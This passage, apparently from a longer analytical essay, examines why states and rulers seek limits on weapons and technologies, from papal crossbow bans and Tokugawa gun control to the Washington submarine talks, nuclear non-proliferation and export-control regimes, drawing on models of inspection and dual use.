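Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts that rulers who are fairly secure, but could lose that security, are the most likely to block innovation. Rulers who face strong political competition have to accept innovation or be replaced by someone who will, while completely secure rulers have little to fear from it. A threat from abroad makes blocking less attractive, because a backward country may lose a war. Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why British and German elites allowed industrialisation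 in the nineteenth century while the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary held back railways and factories.

*Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000) distinguishes losing income from losing power. Groups that would lose only income from a new technology, such as craftsmen facing a machine, usually lack the political strength to stop it. Groups that have power and expect a technology to take it from them are both able and motivated to stop it. So a count of complaints about a technology will overstate the number of restrictions that follow.

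### When limits hold

Crootof (2015), an article on autonomous weapons, looked for common features of successful weapons bans and supports Watts's claim that effective weapons resist limits. Successful bans tend to cover weapons that cause needless suffering, cannot be aimed properly, are not very useful, or have a substitute. States accepted a ban on permanently blinding lasers partly because lasers that dazzle temporarily do the same job. It also helps if the ban is clear and narrow, earlier rules exist, the public cares, and enough of the right states join. Most failed bans covered weapons that were very effective and, at the time, the only way to do a particular job.

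Crootof calls state commitment the best indicator that a weapons ban will succeed, but that is close to saying that bans succeed when states want them to. The claim that a weapon causes needless suffering predicts little by itself, because campaigners make it about nearly every weapon they oppose.

Scharre and Lamberth sort such factors into desirability and feasibility. A limit's desirability depends on the weapon's military value, weighed against how horrible states think it is, which includes any threat it poses to the social or political order. Feasibility depends on whether the line between allowed and forbidden is clear, whether armies can obey the rule in practice, whether others can check compliance, and how many states have to agree. Early twentieth-century limits on submarines and aerial bombing failed because states, after showing some restraint at the start of the fighting, found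 the rules unworkable in combat.

Scharre and Lamberth think armies keep to limits in wartime because they fear reprisals, and that international disapproval does little. A challenger that cannot retaliate in kind gives an incumbent no such reason for restraint. This fits Orwell's guess that the great powers would spare one another and keep threatening everyone else.

#### Enough inspection, but not too much

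Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that even when two rivals would both be better off without an arms race, they may not agree to stop because inspections reveal too much. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain the failure, since a state could let inspectors in. But a visit that proves a base holds no forbidden missiles may also show how to attack the base.

In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other watches it. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the first state keeps to a deal without inspections if

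[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other state detects it before it succeeds, and k is the programme's cost. G is what the cheater gains from success, compared with being caught and punished. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is also the most the watching state can offer as a reward for good behaviour. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

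Suppose S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. If a programme has a 20% chance of succeeding each period, the watcher needs at least a 38% chance of catching it. If the programme's chance of success is 30%, the watcher needs a chance of about 71%. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer watching.

Spies and satellites may provide enough information to catch cheating. If they don't, the state being watched has to admit inspectors, and the inspections must not reveal so much that the watching state would do better to break the deal and attack. No deal is possible if catching cheating requires more inspection than is safe to allow.

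Britain and France were in this position between the world wars. Britain refused inspections of its forces because inspectors would have discovered weaknesses, and France would not accept general limits without inspections because it feared German rearmament. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

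Coe and Vaynman note that their three cases, which also include the Cold War, account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows the cases matter, but not that the trade-off caused 40% of the failures to control arms. The model also includes only two states, and it explains little about armed groups that no inspector could visit.

Its most surprising result, which contradicts Watts and Crootof, is that the two states could always reach a deal, however useful the weapon, if inspections revealed nothing except cheating. In this theory, a more useful weapon requires more inspection, and the deal fails if being inspected is too dangerous. In the 1970s the superpowers limited long-range nuclear missiles, which were among the most effective weapons ever made. That is hard to explain if effectiveness decides whether states can agree on limits.

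#### Technologies with civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make inspection hard. Nearly all weapons technology has civilian uses, so they look at two more specific properties. The first is how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, which determines how much inspection a limit needs. The second is how many military and economic uses the technology has, because an inspector will come across more secrets when there are more uses.

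| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles to a limit | Warships, aircraft: limits possible if inspectors see little or spies do the checking |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel production: limits possible with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, space systems after 1970: limits almost always fail |

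Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies, which gave 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time. Five cases fell into the worst category, the "dead zone". Only one of those, biotechnology, had led to a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

The technologies that changed category are the best evidence, because most other things about them stayed the same. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze. The Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for spaceflight and for missiles, so the United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had become a different kind of machine. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides signed limits. Space technology changed in the opposite direction,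 as satellites became more useful and harder to tell apart, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

Relations between the superpowers also changed in those years. Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies themselves, and other historians might classify some of them differently. They also left out technologies that only improve other weapons or form part of them, such as microprocessors. Much military AI fits that description, so applying the dead zone to AI is a plausible guess more than a finding.

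#### Who controls supply

Inspection matters less if a state cannot obtain the technology. The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) that nuclear weapons spread when many suppliers compete to sell reactors and fuel plants. Buyers can then play suppliers off against one another, and suppliers afraid of losing a sale will ask for fewer safeguards. Great powers try to stop this, and Gheorghe expects them to do best when there is only one great power and worst when there are several. If there are two, she expects them to do better when they are friendly than when they are hostile.

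Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014. This decline fits the theory, but the seven include the United States and the Soviet Union, the powers that were supposed to stop other states from acquiring the weapons. Without those two, the rate barely fell during the Cold War, from one new nuclear state every six years in the early period to one every eight years in the late period. It fell more afterward, to one in 24 years. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that rivalry among the United States, Russia and China is now weakening the cooperation on which the system rested.

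None of these theories explains timing well, since a technology's properties often stay the same for years before anyone signs an agreement. Vaynman (2026) explains timing through domestic politics. Leadership changes or unrest in a rival state make its intentions uncertain, which can push states that used to rely on informal understandings, or that expected to be deceived, to try a formal agreement.

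### Three predictions

**Incumbents seek limits on equalizing technologies.** This prediction follows from Watts on disruptiveness, the collusion theory and, for firms, Stigler. Incumbents will usually prefer a limit on the technology's spread, or a licence whose requirements they can easily meet, to a complete ban. The prediction would be weakened if incumbents often gave equalizing technologies away, as the superpowers did for a time in the 1950s, or if most demands for limits came from challengers or from people outside the contest. It would also fail if incumbents sought limits on entrenching technologies just as often, because their requests would then be unrelated to whom the technology helps.

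**Laggards seek limits on technologies that entrench leaders.** A state that cannot afford a weapon loses little by banning it and gains a good deal if its rival has to give it up. Laggards should therefore ask for bans on possession or use that apply to everyone, and should resent limits on the weapon's spread. Laggards can also try to catch up, and Watts notes that some states without nuclear weapons have spent heavily on getting them. It would count against the prediction if laggards refused equal bans, or if leaders proposed most of the limits on expensive weapons. Leaders do have a reason to propose such limits, which is to save money. Scharre and Lamberth say that the states that signed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 mainly wanted to avoid the cost of a naval arms race.

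**Limits hold where few actors control supply or where the limited technology is of little use.** Gheorghe and the collusion theory support the supply claim, while Watts and Crootof support the usefulness claim. A lasting limit on a useful technology with many independent makers would count against this theory, as would the collapse of a limit on a technology controlled by a few cooperating suppliers. Lasting limits on useless weapons prove little. Coe and Vaynman would add that states can still limit useful weapons with several makers if they can check on one another safely.

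Together, the predictions explain why Watts found so many failures. Equalizing technologies are usually cheap and simple enough for many people to make, so the limits that incumbents want most are the least likely to hold. The exceptions should be technologies that are easy to use but hard to make. A closed AI model is one, at least until someone else releases an equally good model that anyone can download.

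None of the three predictions can be tested if historians classify a technology after learning what happened to it. They might call a weapon useless because a ban on it lasted, or an equalizer because a king tried to ban it. Experts already disagree about how effective chemical weapons are. Watts says they never offered enough military advantage to count as effective, which makes the ban on them an easy success. Crootof says they have proved useful in many situations, which makes the ban an exception to the rule.

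Nuclear weapons are also hard to classify. They entrench rich states, because few states can afford them, but they also equalize, because a small state that has one can deter a large state. The classification should therefore specify which contest it describes and rely on what people could know when the restriction was first proposed, such as the price, the skill needed, the number of makers and the available defences. Predictions about who asks for limits should also take into account what people believed at the time, since a ruler who wrongly expects a machine to cause a revolution will still try to ban it.

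## Limits on weapons that helped the weaker side

Crossbows, handguns, privateers and submarines each gave weaker fighters some chance against stronger ones, and someone powerful tried to limit each of them. All four were disruptive in Watts's sense, and he finds that limits on such weapons usually fail. The main exception is Japan, whose rulers kept guns scarce for about 250 years.

### The crossbow

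A crossbow has a catch that holds the string back, so aiming one takes far less strength and practice than aiming an ordinary bow. With a little instruction, a commoner could kill a knight who had trained for years and owned costly horses and armour. Scharre and Lamberth quote the military historian N. H. Mallett, who wrote that the ruling class saw the weapon as "a great equalizer".

Popes tried twice to limit use of the crossbow. Urban II condemned shooting at Christians in 1097, and Innocent II repeated the ban at the Second Lateran Council in 1139. *The Canons of the Second Lateran Council, 1123*, a Medieval Sourcebook translation with the wrong year in its title, has the pope forbidding the "deadly and God-detested art" of slingers and archers against Christians. Other translations have "crossbowmen" in place of "slingers". Offenders faced anathema, a formal curse that cut them off from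 the Church. The decree gives no reason beyond God's hatred of the practice, so every account of the motive is an inference.

The best-known explanation for the limits on crossbows is political. Knights despised a weapon that cancelled out their skill at hand-to-hand fighting, and medieval artists put crossbows in the hands of demons. Scharre and Lamberth think the most likely motive was fear of commoners killing knights and upsetting the social order. The idea that crossbows broke the code of chivalry is much the same explanation, since the code honoured the kind of fighting in which knights excelled. Scharre and Lamberth reject the theory that people found killing from a distance inhuman, noting that ordinary bows shoot farther and had long been used without objection.

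The wording of the ban weakens this argument because it also covers archers, and the special threat from crossbows can't explain a ban on both. *War and Chivalry*, quoted by a contributor to the forum History Stack Exchange, treats the ban as an extension of the Peace and Truce of God, a church campaign to reduce fighting among Christians. The same council told Christians not to fight one another from Wednesday evening to Monday morning, or at all around Christmas and Easter, and to leave priests, merchants and farmers alone at all times. Marek's *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie* (2023), a Polish study of church thinking about the ban, also concludes that the ban's main purpose was to limit war itself.

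The campaign to limit war best fits the text of the ban, which covered every bow but protected only Christians. Some have read the ban more narrowly. H. J. Schroeder, who translated the canons in 1937, thought the pope meant a sort of tournament in which men shot for wagers. Others have suggested that Innocent wanted to weaken King Roger II of Sicily, who had backed a rival pope and whom the council excommunicated. Nobles may have welcomed the ban for their own reasons, but churchmen wrote it, and it doesn't mention knights.

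Soldiers ignored the ban. By the end of the twelfth century crossbows were in wide use, and they remained the standard missile weapon in France until firearms replaced them. Marek notes that church lawyers held that the ban did not apply in a just war, and few rulers think their own wars unjust. The historian Stacey points out in *The Age of Chivalry* that the papacy itself hired hundreds of crossbowmen to fight the emperor Frederick II. In the text of the 1215 Magna Carta published by The Magna Carta Project, King John promises only to send home foreign crossbowmen, knights and other mercenaries, though some reference works say the charter banned crossbows. Conrad III of Germany may have kept crossbows out of his armies for thirteen years, but the best evidence that contributors to History Stack Exchange found was an encyclopedia entry and a 1961 magazine article.

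Incumbents may have had more to fear from the longbow than from the crossbow. Allen and Leeson (2015), in *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption*, argue that late medieval rulers choosing between the two had to weigh safety from foreign enemies against safety from their own subjects. The longbow was the better weapon in battle, but it was cheap, and a population skilled in using it could rebel. They think that only England was stable enough to take the risk, and that kings in France and Scotland stayed with the crossbow. If so, the crossbow, though famous as an equalizer, was by the late Middle Ages the weapon preferred by kings who feared rebellion.

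### Handguns in England and Japan

Early handguns were slow and inaccurate, but a foot soldier could quickly learn to kill an armoured horseman with one, or a swordsman who had trained since childhood. Rulers in England and Japan tried to limit who had these guns.

In 1523 Henry VIII forbade anyone with an income below £100 a year to own a gun, which in practice reserved guns for the upper class. A 1541 law also covered crossbows and set a fine of £10. Its stated grounds were robberies and murders with short guns, and the decline of practice with the longbow, which England had long relied on for defence. Fear of armed commoners may have played a part, but crime and archery were real concerns too. People living within twelve miles of the Scottish border were exempt, according to the summary in the Firearms Research Center's *33 Hen. 8, ch. 6 (1541)*, evidently because the king did not want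 to disarm the subjects most likely to be attacked by an enemy.

Henry gave the rest of the country a similar exemption when England went to war with France in 1543, allowing every male aged sixteen or over to shoot. He withdrew the permission after the peace of 1546, but by then he had done much to spread guns. Schwoerer, in *Gun Culture in Early Modern England*, describes how he built up an industry to make artillery and handguns for war, at first in London and with many immigrant workers, and how guns for recreation followed. Gunn and Gromelski, in *Firearms accidents in sixteenth-century England*, used coroners' reports on fatal accidents to study who had guns outside the army. Craftsmen were prominent among the early users, and by the end of the century the most frequent owners were yeomen, farmers who ranked below the gentry. Accident reports are an imperfect guide to ownership, but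 they suggest that the income limit did not keep guns among the rich.

Guns reached Japan in the mid-1500s, during a long civil war, and feudal lords bought them in large numbers. Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried them in the invasion of Korea in 1592. Tokugawa Ieyasu took control of the whole country in 1603, and his family ruled it as shoguns until 1867. The Tokugawa were the incumbents, and their most likely challengers were other lords with armies.

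Japan's new government restricted guns by taking control of the people who made them. It never outlawed guns, so there are no stated reasons for a ban to examine. In 1607 it ordered gunsmiths to move to the city of Nagahama and required official permission for every order, and it approved almost none except its own. From 1609 it paid the gunsmiths a salary whether they made guns or not, and paid very high prices for the few it bought. Some gunsmiths took up sword making anyway, because there was more work. Through the 1600s and 1700s the government ordered a few dozen large guns in even years and 250 to 300 small ones in odd years. At that rate, a century's output of small guns would have armed about 3% of the country's half a million samurai, the hereditary warrior class.

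This account, which relies heavily on Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun*, overstates how far guns disappeared. Farmers kept many of them, officially registered, to drive boar and deer off their fields. But guns did lose their place in war, and gun technology in Japan stopped advancing. When the American commodore Matthew Perry sailed into Tokyo Bay in 1853 to force the country to open to trade, the shore defences had cannon more than 200 years old that fired six- to eight-pound shot, while Perry's fired 64-pound shot. The shogunate fell fourteen years later, and the government that replaced it built a modern army as fast as it could.

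Culture helped the Tokugawa restrict guns. Swords were central to samurai identity, guns were foreign, and samurai made up 7% to 10% of the population, compared with under 1% for the warrior class in European countries. But Scharre and Lamberth think politics was decisive. Japan was an island country with weak neighbours, and apart from a rebellion by a Christian minority in 1637, it had no serious internal war. Henry VIII faced threats from France and Scotland, so he needed a population that could shoot, regardless of his views on commoners having guns.

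### Privateers

A privateer was a privately owned ship licensed by its government to capture enemy merchant ships. The owners and crew sold what they captured and kept most of the money. Licensing privateers let a country with many merchant ships and few warships raise a raiding fleet in weeks, largely at private expense. The United States entered the War of 1812 with fewer than twenty warships, but its privateers captured more than a thousand British ships during the war.

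Britain had the largest navy and merchant fleet, so it had the most to lose from privateering. In 1856, at the end of the Crimean War, Britain, France and five other powers signed the Declaration of Paris, which begins "Privateering is, and remains, abolished." The signatories' stated aim was to end disputes over the law of the sea between warring and neutral countries. Britain made a concession too, giving up its claim to seize enemy goods from neutral ships unless the goods were contraband.

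The United States refused to sign. Secretary of State William Marcy replied that a country without a large permanent navy needed to be able to call on private ships in wartime, much as it called on volunteers on land. He offered to accept the ban if navies also stopped seizing private property at sea, which would have taken the same kind of raiding away from Britain. The offer failed. It would have bound every navy, which fits the prediction about laggards.

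The American position on privateering changed as the United States went from being the weaker side at sea to the stronger one. In 1861 the Confederacy, which had almost no navy, began licensing privateers, and President Lincoln's government offered to sign the Declaration. Britain and France would accept the signature only if it did not affect the Civil War, so Washington dropped the idea. In 1898, at war with Spain and with the stronger fleet, the United States announced that it would not use privateers, though it has never signed the Declaration.

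Privateering died out, but it is hard to say how much the Declaration contributed. Private owners could not build ships to match armoured steam warships, and Confederate privateers soon had few places to sell their captures, because the Union blockaded the South and neutral countries closed their ports to them. Governments also kept raiding merchant ships with their own navies, so they gave up less than the Declaration's wording suggests. Half a century later, the submarine made such raiding far more dangerous to Britain than privateers had ever been.

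### Submarines

Delegates at the Hague peace conference of 1899 expected submarines to help small countries. Submarines then had a short range and seemed useful mainly for guarding a coast, and a state that could not afford a large navy could still buy a few. Russia proposed a ban, and the conference voted it down.

In the First World War, submarines proved more important as a weapon against merchant ships. Under the law of the sea, a warship had to give warning before capturing or sinking an enemy merchant ship and make sure that the crew reached safety. A submarine that surfaced to do this was no longer hidden, and it had no room for another ship's crew. German submarines followed the rules at first, but this became dangerous because Britain had armed its merchant ships and later told them to ram surfaced submarines. In 1915 the United States proposed that both sides use submarines against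 merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed, but Britain refused, arguing in part that submarines could not obey such rules. After periods of attack and restraint, Germany adopted a settled policy of sinking ships without warning in early 1917.

#### The argument at Washington

Britain wanted to abolish submarines when the naval powers met in Washington in November 1921 to limit their fleets. Lord Lee, the minister responsible for the British navy, argued for abolition on 22 December. The *Evening Post* ("Case for Abolition") and the *Manawatu Standard* ("Submarines in Warfare"), both New Zealand newspapers, printed long cable reports of the session.

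Lee began with the claim that the submarine was the legitimate weapon of weaker powers and a cheap way to defend a long coast. He called it a poor defence because attacking ships would be fast and well equipped against submarines, and methods of finding and destroying submarines had improved more than the submarines had. Germany had lost 203 of its 375 submarines. They had barely touched the British battle fleet, and 15 million soldiers had crossed the Channel without a death except on hospital ships. Submarines had succeeded only against merchant ships, sinking 12 million tons and drowning more than 20,000 civilians. Lee argued that a country that did not control the surface of the sea had the most to fear from submarines, because they were the greatest danger to its shipping. He added that if anyone needed them for defence, it was the British Empire, which was ready to give them up.

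Lee answered the cost argument by saying that the conference surely did not want to make war cheap, and that submarine warfare was cheap only for the attacker. By his count, Germany never had more than nine or ten submarines at sea at once, and Britain needed an average of 3,000 vessels to deal with them. His German figure is too low for 1917, when there were often more than thirty at sea, but the imbalance was real. Lee's complaint is much the same as the one armies now make about cheap drones.

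But Lee's argument was inconsistent, because if submarines were nearly useless to a weak country, Britain had little reason to worry about weak countries having them. Yet he admitted that the threat to food supplies had been the British government's greatest anxiety of the war. A weaker power could not defeat the British fleet, but with submarines it might starve Britain anyway. Lee also offered to scrap Britain's whole submarine fleet, which he called the most efficient in the world, if others did the same. The offer was generous in tonnage, but it would have left Britain with one of the two largest surface fleets in the world and removed the main danger to its trade.

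None of the other four powers supported him. Albert Sarraut, for France, called the submarine mainly a defensive weapon and said that France needed long-range boats to protect its distant colonies. He also argued that large submarines were more humane because they had room to rescue crews. Italy and Japan wanted to keep submarines too. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, read out an advisory committee's report that described submarines as particularly a weapon of weak naval powers. The committee still wanted a large American submarine force, because the United States was short of cruisers and had outlying possessions to protect. Douglas found in *The Submarine and The Washington Conference of 1921* (1974) that by the time the conference opened, the navies' practical interest in submarines had almost completely overcome the moral outrage of 1918.

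The United States proposed limits on tonnage, and revised them after Lee's speech. Leo Amery, a junior navy minister, gave these figures in the UK Parliament:

| | Submarines built and building (tons) | First American proposal | Second American proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 94,600 | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| Britain | 80,476 | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| Japan | 32,219 | 54,000 | 31,452 |
| France | 30,873 | 31,500 | 31,391 |
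| Italy | 20,257 | 31,500 | 21,000 |

The first proposal would have let every country except the United States build more, and Lee complained that a conference on limiting navies was about to make submarines the only type of ship whose numbers could grow. The second would have cut the American fleet by more than a third and the British by a quarter, and left the other three roughly unchanged. France rejected the second proposal and asked for 90,000 tons. It had accepted a battleship fleet about a third the size of Britain's, and submarines were a cheaper way to make up the difference. In an article for the Naval Submarine League, Lawrence Douglas writes that France saw the submarine as a great equalizer. France and Italy had already suspected in 1919 that abolishing submarines was a way for countries with adequate navies to keep the others weak.

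#### Rules instead of a ban

That left rules on how to use submarines. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, doubted the rules' value because he thought a desperate country would not respect rules written in peacetime. The conference still drew up a treaty requiring submarines to follow the same rules as surface warships when dealing with merchant ships, but France never ratified it, so it did not take effect.

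The naval powers tried again in London in 1930. Britain, the United States and Japan each accepted a limit of 52,700 tons of submarines, and all five powers agreed to a maximum size for each boat. Any signatory could exceed the limits if another country's shipbuilding threatened its security. The powers also wrote the rules about merchant ships into the treaty and reaffirmed them in a 1936 protocol, which Germany accepted too.

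By 1930 the United States supported abolishing submarines. Douglas attributes the change partly to its most likely enemy now being Japan instead of Britain. Japan had been willing to abolish submarines in 1919, but moved away from that position as it came to see their use in defending its empire against the United States. According to a Comms Museum summary of the five powers' views, Italy argued that abolition would favour the stronger navies, and that submarines were the only weapon that gave weaker navies, which had no battleships, some chance against them. Italy was still willing to discuss abolition if everyone joined. The same summary lists 47 submarines under construction for France and 10 for Britain.

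The American delegation also pointed out that submarines cost about twice as much per ton as the largest warships. Submarines were still the cheaper weapon for a weak navy, because even a small one was useful. At twice the price per ton, a 1,000-ton submarine would cost about a seventeenth as much as a 35,000-ton battleship, the largest the Washington treaty allowed.

The rules lasted a few weeks into the next war. On 3 September 1939 Hitler ordered German submarines to give merchant ships warning. Britain again armed its merchant ships, and even unarmed ones could now radio a submarine's position to the navy, so a submarine that gave warning risked attack by warships. Germany soon allowed attacks without warning on ships that used their radios when stopped, and the exceptions grew until every major navy was sinking merchant ships on sight. The United States had called for abolishing submarines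 as recently as 1935, but hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 its navy ordered "unrestricted air and submarine warfare" against Japan.

Scharre and Lamberth blame the design of the submarine rules for their failure. The rules allowed submarines but forbade them to fight in the only way that worked, whereas a complete ban would have given both sides a clear limit to follow. But a complete ban had little chance of adoption because the weaker navies understood that it would help the stronger ones.

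### Why Japan's limit lasted

The Tokugawa had two advantages that others who tried to limit weapons lacked. No foreign enemy threatened Japan for two and a half centuries, and a single government controlled the gunmakers. The popes had neither advantage, since Europe's rulers were constantly at war and bought crossbows wherever they liked. Henry VIII had some influence over English gunmakers, whom he had encouraged, but he needed their guns to fight France. At Washington, all five rival powers could build submarines, and Hughes pointed out that countries outside the conference could too.

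In 1919 the victors of the First World War banned Germany from owning submarines. The ban worked briefly because they could inspect a defeated country. It weakened as they became less willing to enforce it, and by 1935 Germany was openly building submarines with Britain's consent.

The absence of enemies was probably the more important of Japan's two advantages. The government still controlled its gunsmiths in 1853, but once Perry's ships arrived the policy became a danger to the country, and Japan's rulers abandoned it. The long peace makes it hard to judge how much the controls achieved. With no battles to fight, lords might have bought few guns even in a free market. But lords who could rearm in secret might have ended the peace, and one case is not enough to separate the effects of the controls from those of the peace.

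The abolition of privateering also lasted, though it had neither advantage. Crootof's point about substitutes explains this better. States could give up private raiders because their navies could still do the raiding. Britain asked for far more when it tried to abolish submarines, because weaker navies had no substitute for them.

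## Limits on weapons that favoured the stronger side, and cases that fit neither pattern

Russia in 1898 fits the prediction that laggards seek limits on expensive weapons. Its war minister wanted to stop a new kind of field gun from spreading, and his proposal grew into the first Hague peace conference.

### The Hague conference of 1899

Older field guns jumped backwards with every shot, and the crew had to aim them again. In 1897 and 1898 the French army began mass-producing a 75-millimetre gun that absorbed its own recoil and could fire about twenty rounds a minute, while Russia's existing guns fired one. According to Stevenson (2018), *The field artillery revolution and the European military balance, 1890-1914*, the Russian war minister, Aleksey Kuropatkin, told Tsar Nicholas II that quick-firing guns would cost Russia 130 million roubles and its rival Austria-Hungary 100 million. He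 proposed that the two empires put off new artillery for ten years and ban field guns that fired more than three rounds a minute.

The foreign minister, Mikhail Muraviev, expected Germany to stop its Austrian ally from accepting. He preferred a general cap on soldiers and military budgets. An official Russian newspaper article, reprinted in Econlib's *The Czar and Disarmament*, put Russia's peacetime army at over a million men and Germany's at 585,000. Russia spent about 772 francs a year on each soldier, while Germany spent 1,162. A freeze on numbers, budgets and inventions would have preserved Russia's lead in men and kept its rivals from pulling further ahead in equipment. The programme Muraviev sent to other governments in January 1899 proposed all three, along with bans on submarines and on dropping explosives from balloons.

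Other governments suspected Russia's motives. Hucker (2015), in *British peace activism and 'new' diplomacy*, reports that Kaiser Wilhelm II thought Russia wanted relief from an arms race it could not afford. The British War Office warned that the talks might be a ruse to shrink the British navy. French generals, though allied with Russia, feared losing their new gun and with it a chance to retake Alsace-Lorraine from Germany. Peace campaigners were more hopeful, and over a million people signed a women's petition supporting the tsar. Nicholas may have shared some of their hopes, since he had been reading Ivan Bloch's book on how destructive the next war would be.

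Russia gave up on an artillery pause before the conference met. By the summer of 1898 its war ministry wrongly believed that Germany already had quick-firing guns, and decided to buy its own. Muraviev's programme did not mention these guns, although its ban on new firearms "of whatever kind" might have covered them. The delegates rejected ceilings on arms spending, and within about a decade every major army had quick-firing guns.

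Russia largely fits the prediction about laggards. It asked for a limit to save money, and dropped the idea when it thought it was falling further behind. But Germany was also behind France in field guns, and its delegation was the most openly hostile to limits. German officers did not know how far behind they were, because France did not show the gun in public until July 1899, as the conference was ending. Germany could also afford to catch up, which a laggard with enough money will often prefer to a limit.

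### The ban on bombing from balloons

The conference did agree to prohibit, for five years, dropping explosives from balloons or "by other new methods of a similar nature". The powers gave up little, because balloons drifted and nobody could aim bombs from them. Britain did not join, but France, Germany, Italy and Japan did, according to the Dutch government's treaty register (Verdragenbank, *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*).

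By the second Hague conference in 1907, airships and aeroplanes had improved and countries had changed sides. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify the renewed ban. France, Germany and Italy were investing in aircraft and did not join. Britain was behind them in the air, but it was an incumbent at sea and worried that aircraft would weaken the protection its navy gave it. Its support for the ban therefore fits both predictions equally well.

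An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in November 1911, during a war with Turkey. Later that month the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told parliament that Turkey had signed the renewed ban but Italy had not (Hansard, 1911). The ban applied only in wars between states that had accepted it, so Italy had broken no promise. Germany had not accepted it either, and its airships bombed the Belgian city of Liège a month after the First World War began.

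### Leaders who limited one another

Leading states have also proposed limits on expensive weapons that they were best at building. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of large warships, and France and Italy 1.75 tons each, for every five tons allowed to Britain and to the United States. By Scharre and Lamberth's count, the resulting naval limits lasted 14 years. Japan resented its ratio and in 1935 announced that it would let the agreements expire.

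The United States and the Soviet Union later agreed to several limits of this kind. In 1972 they restricted missile defences and froze the construction of launchers for intercontinental missiles. In 1987 they banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These limits worked while the two superpowers only had to worry about each other. The United States announced in 2001 that it would leave the missile defence treaty because of North Korea and Iran. Russia complained that the 1987 treaty did not restrict China, and tested missiles that the treaty banned. The 1987 treaty collapsed in 2019.

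These treaties do not fit a theory based only on incumbents and challengers. The superpowers were rivals of similar strength, and each accepted a limit because the other did too. Both saved money and reduced the risk of a war that neither wanted, while weaker states gained or lost little.

### Nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, allows five states to keep nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The exception covers only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The two superpowers wrote the core of the treaty and submitted identical drafts in 1967. States without the bomb pressed for something in return, and got a right to civilian nuclear power and a promise that the five would "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament.

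When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, many people expected 25 to 30 states to have nuclear weapons within a few decades. Nine have them now. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn. Scharre and Lamberth call this a tremendous success and credit the treaty with containing or reversing the nuclear ambitions of Libya, Syria, South Korea, Iran and South Africa. But the forecast was a guess, so the gap between it and nine does not measure the treaty's effect. Some states did not want a bomb, some relied on an ally that had one, and states that badly wanted one could refuse to sign. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the success largely to how hard the weapons are to build.

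The five have done much less to keep their own promise. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nine nuclear states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. All nine states continued to modernise their arsenals in 2025.

Many states without the bomb have since tried to ban it for everyone. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to develop, possess or use nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear states took part in the talks or has joined the treaty, so it has not reduced any arsenal. The theory predicts that laggards will propose an equal ban like this one and that leaders will refuse it.

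Most of America's allies also stayed away from the 2017 talks. They have no nuclear weapons but rely on American ones to deter attack. Sweden, which was then outside any alliance, voted for the ban. Tytti Erasto, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told DW (2026) that nuclear policy in Sweden and Finland has changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and both countries joined NATO. Neither country has built a bomb. A weaker state's position on a weapon therefore depends partly on whether a stronger ally has it.

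### Agreements among suppliers

States that make advanced weapons have also agreed among themselves to limit exports. The Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) has 35 members and covers missiles and drones that could carry nuclear weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) has 42 members and covers conventional arms, from tanks to small arms, and technologies with military uses. Scharre and Lamberth call such agreements "security cartels" because many members own the weapons whose spread they limit. Neither agreement is legally binding or requires members to give up their own weapons.

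Members rarely have a reason to cheat, since they want to keep their advantage. The agreements are weak where outsiders can make or buy the technology themselves. Few countries can produce the enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a nuclear bomb, but a state that wants a drone can start with civilian engines, cameras and navigation chips. China, the largest maker of small drones, belongs to neither agreement. Scharre and Lamberth judge that both agreements have had some success, but that the spread of drones has seriously weakened the missile agreement. Wassenaar's members also decide by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block new controls aimed at itself.

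The Australia Group, founded in 1985, limits exports that could help a country make chemical or biological weapons. Scharre and Lamberth rate it more highly. Its members have already agreed to give up these weapons themselves, so it is not a cartel of the same kind. Importers can still resent the controls, but they cannot say the exporters are keeping the weapons for themselves.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

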